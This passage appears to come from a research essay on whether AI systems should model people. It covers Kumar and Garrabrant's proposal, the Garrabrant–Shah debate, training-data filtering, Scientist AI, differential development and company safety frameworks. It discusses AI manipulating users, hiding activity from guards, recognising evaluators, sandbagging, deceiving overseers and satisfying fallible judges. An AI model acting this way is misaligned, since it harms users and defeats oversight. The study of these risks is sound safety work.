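Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that developers will make mistakes when they build the first very powerful systems. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a system's objective, a system built to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, while a system with an accurate model of human values might pursue whatever people most want to avoid. Even a system that correctly valued human welfare could be extorted, since others could threaten people to control it. Modeling humans might well prevent many ordinary mistakes, but Kumar and Garrabrant argue that it makes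 the worst outcomes more likely, because those outcomes depend on information about what people value.

Modelling people could also help a system manipulate them, because knowing what people overlook and how they will react makes it easier to hide its activities or talk its way past a guard. Kumar and Garrabrant describe modelling people as very close to manipulating them "in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that does one into a system that does the other. But removing human models would only partly protect against manipulation. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 often changed people's minds without first working out what they thought, although it did better when it was told their views.

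Kumar and Garrabrant briefly raise two other concerns. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious, in which case mistreating it would be wrong. A system that predicts goal-directed people might also develop goal-directed parts of its own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think modeling people increases this risk only slightly.

### The debate between Garrabrant and Shah

Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, was sceptical of the proposal and debated it with Garrabrant in February 2021. Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on the source of its feedback. People could train a physics system without teaching it much about themselves, but a marketing system has to model customers no matter how its developers train it.

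Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback also matters. A system learns little about people if they only mark its physics answers as right or wrong, but it learns how they think if they also judge its reasoning, as many safety proposals require. Shah agreed, and guessed, purely as an illustration, that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, but in a marketing system by only about 1%. On either view, a chatbot trained on engagement signals would learn a lot about people, because its task is conversation and its feedback is how users react.

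Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about whether overseers could tell modelling from manipulation. By 2021 the difficulty of doing so had become Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models. He thought that after 20 years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. On this view, a ban on all thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Shah agreed that oversight becomes harder as the permitted behaviour gets closer to manipulation, but was more optimistic that researchers could manage it, for example by inspecting the concepts a system has learned or checking what it would have done in other circumstances.

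Later research suggests that even Garrabrant's easier task is difficult. Holmov and colleagues' first probes did much worse on natural conversations than on prompts with explicit cues, so an inspector who finds no model of the user may have used a poor probe. Steering experiments show that researchers can already find some of these representations, but finding them does not reveal how the system uses them. A system might represent the sleepless user's loneliness in the same way whether it uses that information to comfort her or to keep her talking.

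Another concern in the debate was that without human models, people could not comment on a system's reasoning. The system would have to learn how to reason from results alone, through something like evolution, and might reach good answers in ways nobody understood. Garrabrant accepted that this risk was serious and did not claim it was smaller than the risk of manipulation. He wanted researchers to study both approaches because he was not satisfied with either, and hardly anyone was working on systems without human models. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

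Shah also doubted that keeping AI ignorant of people would remain a safeguard as systems became more capable. A system slightly more intelligent than people would struggle to deceive them if it knew nothing about them. But a far more intelligent system with its own goals would probably want resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who controlled them, and it might learn very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that the approach could only be temporary, since someone would eventually have to build human values into the future.

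Despite these disagreements, Shah supported directing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. This recommendation only requires choosing which tasks to develop AI for, not building a system that knows nothing about people.

### Usefulness and competition

Shah had earlier objected that a system without human models would not be very useful. Developers have to select the behaviour they want from a vast number of possibilities, and each bit of information halves that number. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant faced more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so identifying one takes

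log₂(10⁴⁰⁰) ≈ 1,329 bits

In Shah's view, a system that has enough information to do what people want must already understand them well. With less information, it will do what they want less reliably.

But not all of this information has to come from a model of people. An architect's plan can specify a house completely while containing little about how its owner thinks. The proposal depends on whether people can write down what they want precisely enough that the system doesn't have to infer the rest. They can do this for a theorem, but the sleepless user can't do it for her decision about whether to leave her boyfriend.

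Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty. Explicit instructions usually omit something people care about, so developers want systems that can work out what was meant. Tasks also contain information about people. A transit network has to suit its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about its designer. Some tasks may be easiest to do by copying how people think, which could give the system a lot of information about their preferences. And even if a system could prove any theorem or build any object atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to use it to make the future better.

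Competition makes the proposal harder to adopt. A company that gave up human models would lose most of the market for tutoring, customer service and companionship, and a competitor could take it. So Shah expected this research to matter mainly if one developer was so far ahead that it could accept making its systems less useful, or if countries coordinated very closely. A system restricted to science also could do little to help align other systems with human values. It might speed up the technology needed for dangerous AI without speeding up the work to make that AI safe.

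### Narrow systems and filtered training data

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated worlds, where it would be less likely to learn about people than if it were trained on human text and video. The leading developers instead train their models on human text before training them to be assistants. These systems already model people, so to follow the proposal, developers would have to use separate systems for some tasks or remove the relevant material from the training data.

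Narrow scientific systems are the clearest example of the first option. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and its AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. People discussing the proposal have cited both as evidence that AI can exceed human ability without modelling people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also lists narrowing a system's knowledge to one field as a way to make it less dangerous. The narrow approach works best when software can score the results, as in Go, and is much harder when people have to judge them.

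Filtering has worked for some kinds of technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject with no observed loss of unrelated abilities, and the models were resistant to retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material.

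Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and passages about medicine from training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its performance in biology fell slightly. An unfiltered model could have matched it on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the figure was only about 1/30.

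A developer can also train a model against the unwanted knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, then interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. A model of about one billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model. That is about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text used in the original training.

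None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of people, which would be much harder. Medicine has its own vocabulary and is concentrated in certain documents, while clues about what people believe and want appear in all kinds of text, including novels, emails and arguments about software. A model can learn something about beliefs from a sentence such as "She hid the letter before he came in", which contains no psychological terms. Small amounts of text that escape filtering can also matter. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases in English documents.

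Removing knowledge of people would probably also do more damage to other abilities. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, performance fell more in biology, the subject closest to medicine, than in general knowledge. Knowledge of people is close to history, law, literature and much of ordinary conversation, so a filter strong enough to remove it might leave a model of little use as an assistant.

Filtering also would not stop a model from learning about its user during a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. The sleepless user tells the chatbot about her loneliness, and stored memory can supply other details about her. A model with a poorer understanding of people would still have this information, though it might make less use of it.

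Developers might have more success removing only certain documents, such as those about how particular laboratories test their models or about individual safety researchers. These are easier to identify than knowledge of people in general, and removing them would do less harm to an assistant's abilities. Removing them might also weaken the reactions to well-known researchers that Zhong and colleagues measured, though a model could still recognise a test from other clues.

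A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can at least learn to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions at about twice the rate of the unfiltered model, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A model with little knowledge of people might likewise learn to refer every emotional conversation to a human, but fail to tell an unhappy user from one in danger.

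### Scientist AI limits goals instead of knowledge

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world, including human behaviour, without having goals of its own. LawZero, the nonprofit developing it, attributes agency to the ability to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. It aims to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep knowledge of people out of a system, but Scientist AI is supposed to understand people, including how they deceive one another.

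Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how this would work. The central component, Q, estimates the probability of a statement y, given some context x and the training data D:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Training rewards accurate explanations of a fixed set of data, and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world or for pleasing a user. The system could therefore estimate how likely the sleepless user is to come back tomorrow after a flattering reply, but it would get no reward if she returned.

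The training data would also separate facts from what people claim. An article stating that coughing stops heart attacks would be recorded as "this article claims that coughing stops heart attacks", and the system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This conversion is meant to keep the system from becoming a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but do not yet provide an algorithm.

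The proposal includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument is that a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a disaster, and nothing in its training would favour that pattern. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster requires 30 such errors and each has a one-in-ten chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 30 is 10⁻³⁰. But if a single flaw in training causes them all, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The proof assumes that training does not happen to favour dangerous patterns, so it is reassuring only if that assumption is plausible.

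Scientist AI also remains largely untested. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA and said they would be essential for training and evaluating Scientist AI's core components at scale.

Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about bugs still applies. If a mistake gave the system a goal, its knowledge of people would be available to serve that goal. Someone could also add a goal deliberately. A short program could ask the predictor about many possible replies, a, and send the one most likely to bring the user back:

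a* = argmaxₐ Q(she returns tomorrow | a)

The predictor would answer each question honestly, but the combined system would be an engagement-maximising chatbot with an excellent user model. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their proof does not cover deliberate misuse, and that others could build the predictor into an agent. Their design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too much. The guardrail would protect the sleepless user only if the people who configure it count keeping her awake as a harm.

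## How to classify the skills for differential development

No one has shown how to build a useful assistant that knows little about people, but developers, funders and governments still have some influence over which skills are developed first and which safeguards are ready by then. To use that influence well, they need a way to classify the skills.

### The origins of differential development

The idea of differential development comes from *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. Bostrom thought people have more influence over how fast technologies develop and in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous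 technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous, so that vaccines, for example, arrive before biological weapons. On this view, a development that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral, unless a responsible country makes it. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to come early because it could help with other dangers, so the principle alone does not settle how to classify a technology.

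*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funding and regulation. Sandberg's book chapter of the same title, based partly on that work, describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for power stations. Defensive technologies protect people from the risky technology, and substitutes do the same job with less risk. For chatbots, a training penalty for endorsing false beliefs would be a safety technology. An assistant that warns a shopper when a seller's chatbot is exploiting their worries would be a defensive technology. A programming assistant that learns a developer's habits from project files, and stores nothing about their moods, would be a substitute for one that profiles the whole person.

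In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink et al. (2024) renamed the approach and set two conditions for using it. Someone has to anticipate what a technology will do, and someone has to be able to change its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Timing is hard to change for conversational AI. Sandberg reviewed past restrictions on technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons. Bans tended to work when a technology needed large, visible facilities, few people wanted it, and one body made and enforced the decision. They tended to fail when people could develop it cheaply and out of sight, had strong incentives to do so, and many parties shared the decision. Training a leading model takes large facilities, but Williams and Carroll's team needed only a small model and a few rounds of training to produce targeted manipulation.

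Businesses are easier to influence than technologies. A 2006 US law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites without outlawing online gambling itself, and Sandberg credits the law with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans. A government could similarly allow chatbots that recognise loneliness but forbid companies to sell advertising based on it.

### Where social skills fit poorly

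Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note, applies the principle of differential development to AI capabilities. Many proposals for an international AI project would give it control of all the most advanced AI development. Forethought would limit the project's monopoly to training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power and also aim at automating AI research, designing chips or producing catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. The note treats automated AI research as the most worrying capability because it could speed up progress so much that people would have little time to respond.

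Companies could continue to develop everything else, and governments would encourage the most helpful capabilities with grants, prizes and advance commitments to pay for them. Forethought's examples, which it calls "artificial wisdom", are forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, help with reaching agreements, and rapid tutoring. Some would be worth sharing even with rivals, since a treaty that benefits both sides is easier to find if both have good tools.

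Persuasion and user modelling are not among the capabilities to limit or to encourage, but several of the capabilities to encourage depend on them. A system that helps two governments reach a treaty has to estimate what each would accept, and one government could use the same estimate to judge how far it could push the other. A tutor has to notice what a pupil misunderstands, and a fraudster looks for the same thing in a victim. A government can fund vaccines without funding pathogens, but when it funds a tutor's ability to understand pupils, it also funds a skill that others could exploit.

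Forethought also warns that outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. With social skills, the change can be very small. A developer who adds a reward for return visits may make a helpful system manipulative without giving it any new skill.

### A test with five questions

Social skill is too broad a category to speed up or slow down as a whole. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) recommends breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory" capabilities, which are smaller skills that a model needs to perform the dangerous action. A standard list of precursory capabilities would give companies clearer warning signs than broad thresholds do.

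It would also identify the skills worth holding back, since blocking one necessary skill blocks the whole action. Recognising vulnerable users seems necessary for the targeted manipulation that Williams and Carroll's team produced. Persuasion does not seem to require working out what a person believes, because o3 changed people's minds while asking hardly any questions. Holding back theory of mind would therefore do more to prevent targeting than to prevent persuasion.

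For each component, a funder can ask what it would be worth to bring it forward:

V = Δt · [B − (1 − d) · H] − Δg · G

Δt is how many years earlier the skill arrives because of the extra work. B is its benefit to safety in each of those years, H is the harm it would add if nobody intervened, and d is the share of that harm that detection prevents. The same work may also bring general AI ability forward by Δg years, at a cost of G per year. Nobody can measure these quantities accurately, but they lead to five questions:

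1. Can developers advance the skill apart from general ability? If they can't, Δg rises along with Δt.
2. Is safety work short of the skill? If it already has enough, B is small.
3. How much does the skill add to harm? This is H.
4. Does its effect depend on the training objective? If so, B and H have no fixed values, and changing the objective may do more good than changing the timing.
5. Can anyone detect misuse? This is d.

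Suppose, with invented numbers, that some work brings forward the skill of noticing distress by one year and general ability by 0.1 years, and that G is 20. In a chatbot trained to help people through a crisis, B might be 10 and H might be 4, with half the harm prevented, so the skill is worth 6. In a chatbot trained to maximise return visits, B might be 2 and H might be 12, with a tenth of the harm prevented, so the skill is worth −10.8. A funder therefore can't tell whether to support work on noticing distress without knowing the chatbot's training objective.

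The third question is what harm an AI skill adds, because people could already deceive and flatter one another without AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a person's resources to the rungs of a ladder that leads to a harmful outcome. An AI skill is dangerous if it supplies a rung that a particular person or group is missing. For example, AI can write propaganda, but a propagandist still needs an audience that trusts the source.

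A company whose chatbot talks to a billion people a week already has a large audience, and many of those people trust the chatbot. The same persuasive skill could therefore add more harm inside a popular product than in the hands of an unknown propagandist. Evaluators who consider only malicious outsiders would miss this risk.

### Why extra support for a commercial skill changes little

The second question also has a financial side. If a skill needs W of work and developers spend R on it each year, it arrives after W / R years. Adding r a year brings it forward by

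Δt = W/R − W/(R + r)

Suppose a commercial skill needs $1 billion of work and companies already spend $500 million a year on it, so it will arrive in two years. A foundation that adds $5 million a year would bring it forward by about seven days. A neglected safety test that needs $20 million of work and receives $2 million a year would take ten years, and the same extra $5 million a year would bring it forward by more than seven years. For the foundation to do as much good by funding the commercial skill, having that skill a year earlier would need to be worth about 360 times as much as having the safety test a year earlier.

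Real research is less predictable than this, but the calculation shows why a skill's usefulness is not enough reason to support it. Companies will pay for a chatbot that understands vague requests, because customers notice the improvement. They have less reason to pay for a study of whether customers still endorse its advice a year later. A company that trains for retention will learn to recognise the mood of someone about to cancel, but it may never look for a slow decline in someone who keeps subscribing.

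Outside support can still influence which version of a commercial skill companies build. Sandberg points out that the first technology to reach a market can set the standard for later ones. A good public method for storing memories without increasing flattery might spread this way, especially if companies could adopt it at little cost.

The same formula applies when a company stops work on a skill. If the company accounted for a fifth of the spending, the skill would arrive after two and a half years instead of two. That delay is useful if safety researchers have a specific test to finish, but it shrinks if rivals spend more or hire researchers who leave the company.

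### Applying the test

In the table, E marks a judgement based mainly on experiments or measurements, and R marks one based on reasoning. The last column gives the course of action that the answers support, which is also a judgement based on reasoning.

| Component | Separable from general ability? | Is safety work short of it? | Added harm | Depends on the objective? | Can anyone detect misuse? | Course favoured |
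|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring task intent | Partly (E) | Little (R) | Low (R) | Yes (R) | Often (E) | Leave to the market, but fund checks |
| Recognising emotion | Can be advanced separately (E) | Yes, for crises (E) | Uncertain (R) | Yes (R) | Partly (E) | Advance crisis detection only |
| Keeping long-term profiles | Yes (E) | No (R) | Moderate, varies by model (E) | Partly (R) | Often (E) | Limit storage and use |
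| Predicting approval | Yes (E) | No (R) | High in simulations (E) | Yes (E) | Poorly (E) | Hold back as a training target |
| Recognising evaluators | Hard to hold back (E) | No (R) | Potentially high (R) | Partly (E) | Poorly (E) | Hold back where possible, and improve tests |
| Choosing persuasive strategies | Can be advanced separately (E) | Only to test defences (R) | Moderate (E) | Yes (R) | Partly (E) | Hold back outside research |

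Inferring intent has the best case of the six skills. Software tests confirmed that user modelling improved Zhou and colleagues' coding agent, and developers of commercial assistants already have strong reason to pursue such gains. They have less reason to fix the overtrust that Zheng and colleagues found after clarifying questions, because those questions also made people more satisfied. Outside funding would do more good if it went toward reducing overtrust, for example through systems that check a recommendation against each requirement the user stated.

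Tencent's researchers improved emotion recognition with little effect on other skills, but nobody has shown how to remove it with as little effect. Commercial chatbots already comfort people fluently, but GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over long exchanges. A funder could therefore support crisis detection without supporting warmer conversation. The researchers it funds should measure false alarms and missed cases rather than user approval.

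Long-term profiles are the easiest component to regulate. A profile is a record on a company's servers, so auditors can inspect it, users can delete it and a law can limit what companies do with it. None of this is possible with a model's social skill, which is spread through its weights. Developers can also reduce harm from memory by storing the assistant's corrections as well as the user's beliefs. Limits would make assistants somewhat less useful, since the coding agent above relied on records of past sessions. But a company could keep a developer's preferred file layout and discard personal details, such as those about a divorce.

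Predicting approval is different because it can become the objective itself, as it partly did in Meta's trial with heart emojis. Developers could use the same kind of predictor more safely after training, by comparing its score for each answer with an independent accuracy score. Answers with high predicted approval but low accuracy are the most likely to contain flattery. No published experiment seems to have tested this safeguard, and it would work poorly for a quarrel between partners, where no independent score exists.

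Limiting social training would not be enough to stop models from recognising evaluators, since o3 learned to mention tests without it. Filtering training data and making test accounts more realistic could help. Safety researchers need to measure how well models recognise evaluators, but they can do so without training a model to get better at it.

Persuasion may need a further division. A doctor who persuades a patient to take a necessary medicine uses some of the same techniques as a salesman selling a useless one. One proposal is to compare how well a model persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of anything. If it moves people by 8 points towards true claims and 7 points towards false ones, truth contributes little to its success. A developer could try to widen that gap instead of raising both numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary optimisation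 may do the opposite, since the instruction that most increased persuasion also made GPT-4o's claims less accurate.

Rating each component alone may understate the harm of combining them in one product. A profile can show which users are lonely, emotion recognition can show when they feel that way, and a reward for approval can reward the system for exploiting that loneliness. The row on emotion is probably the least certain. If the comparison of three training rewards proposed earlier found that training a model to read feelings also made it better at recognising testers, the case for advancing even crisis detection would weaken.

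### How companies and governments classify persuasion

Official documents differ on whether persuasion belongs with the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy in its first safety framework, a beta version from December 2023. The highest level for persuasion described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

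The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. A tracked capability must now create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. It instead addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

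OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion fails. Speed is a likely one, because manipulation usually works gradually and people can often respond. But the framework also has research categories for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria, and persuasion is not among those either. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to this and reported that even o3 had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

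OpenAI's framework still covers parts of the subject under other names. Its research category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or help. Another research category covers models that deceive their overseers, and a third covers sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in evaluations than in real conditions. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to use a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

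By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, in the third version of its framework. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest version found, keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company still labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself.

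Google DeepMind has also begun to define lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One such level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can discover enough about its setting, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Reaching this level triggers periodic risk assessments, including of the model's use inside the company. Manipulation has no tracked level, so the framework has no step between ordinary persuasion and severe harm.

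A study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March could help fill this gap. The researchers randomly assigned people to no AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model not explicitly told to. They measured both efficacy (whether the model changes people's minds) and propensity (how readily it uses manipulative methods). Propensity is closer to the question about objectives, because a model may be able to manipulate people yet rarely do so. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, welcomes the tracked levels but notes a broader weakness, which is that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

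Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Pistillo, the second draft already included commitments to adopt a safety framework and identify the pathways by which a model could cause harm. The final Code of July 2025 lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The manipulation category covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has agreed to assess this risk in Europe even though it dropped it from its own tracked categories.

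After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out shared priorities for safety research. To avoid hazardous capabilities, they advise limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence. Developers can restrict what an agent can do, remove knowledge of a dangerous field, or use a less intelligent model for a simple task. The contributors caution that removing knowledge also prevents some good uses, and that determined retraining can usually restore it. Their examples are biological hazards and fake nude images, not social skills.

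They discuss flattery separately, as a failure to specify what a system should do, and recommend measuring it before release and expanding access gradually, as in a clinical trial. They also recommend monitoring conversations to identify vulnerable users, which requires the same inference that Williams and Carroll's model used to target such users. A developer could reduce the danger by running the monitor as a separate system and keeping its results out of any training that rewards user approval or retention.

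Most of these classifications fit outsiders misusing a model better than a company training its own model on the wrong signal. Google DeepMind lists manipulation under misuse, and OpenAI's remaining measures focus on political influence and abuse of its products. In Fortune, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised OpenAI's 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. That omission matters because engagement training can change a model's objective without making it more capable. The HH version of GPT-4o would have passed a test of dangerous capabilities as easily as the previous version.

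### Advance, restrain or redirect

People who want to advance social skills argue that AI systems will gain power over people's lives anyway, and that it is safer if they understand people first. A system that understands why someone made a request is less likely to fulfil it disastrously. If Carlsmith's reply to the genie argument is right, a richer concept of human welfare is also an easier target for training. Delay also harms people, such as a suicidal user whose chatbot takes a joke literally. However, companies already supply most of the skill, so extra effort speeds it up very little. The position also relies on later training to direct the skill towards people's welfare.

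Those who favour restraint argue first that manipulation is hard to detect. A chatbot that manipulates 2% of its users can pass a random audit, and one that recognises its auditors can pass a targeted one. Until testers can reliably catch such behaviour, every improvement in these skills increases how much a system could manipulate people without anyone noticing. Companies could still build models that understand people while keeping memory off by default, declining to train on return visits and releasing persuasive models only to researchers. But models learn much of the skill from ordinary human text, and companies that take these steps could lose customers to those that don't. A general slowdown would also delay the detection of scams and crises.

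A third group would leave the skills alone and change the objective and the tests. Its best argument is that the same inference can comfort the sleepless user or keep her awake, so the inference is the wrong thing to control. Developers can penalise agreement with false beliefs, judge advice by its later results and compare how a model treats different users. These measures work on existing models and need no agreement between rivals. However, companies would have to give up a signal that predicts revenue, and researchers can observe a system's objective only indirectly. Friedl and colleagues also prove that a system trained by fallible judges may learn to satisfy the judges. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also restore the old objective.

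A simple model shows what the three groups disagree about. Suppose harm is proportional to s × m, where s is a system's skill at influencing people and m is the share of cases in which its objective conflicts with their interests. If s doubles, harm falls by a fifth when m drops from 10% to 4%, but rises by a fifth when m drops only to 6%. Supporters of advancing the skills expect better understanding to reduce m quickly. Supporters of restraint doubt this and want to limit s until developers have reduced m by other means. The third group works on m directly and accepts whatever s the market produces.

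No one has measured how m changes as s rises. HearsayBench is only weak evidence, because many of the failures it found may come from ignorance of local conditions rather than a conflicting objective. A better study would test how well successive versions of one model read and influence people, and count how often each version chooses an answer that the user would approve of over one that would serve the user better.
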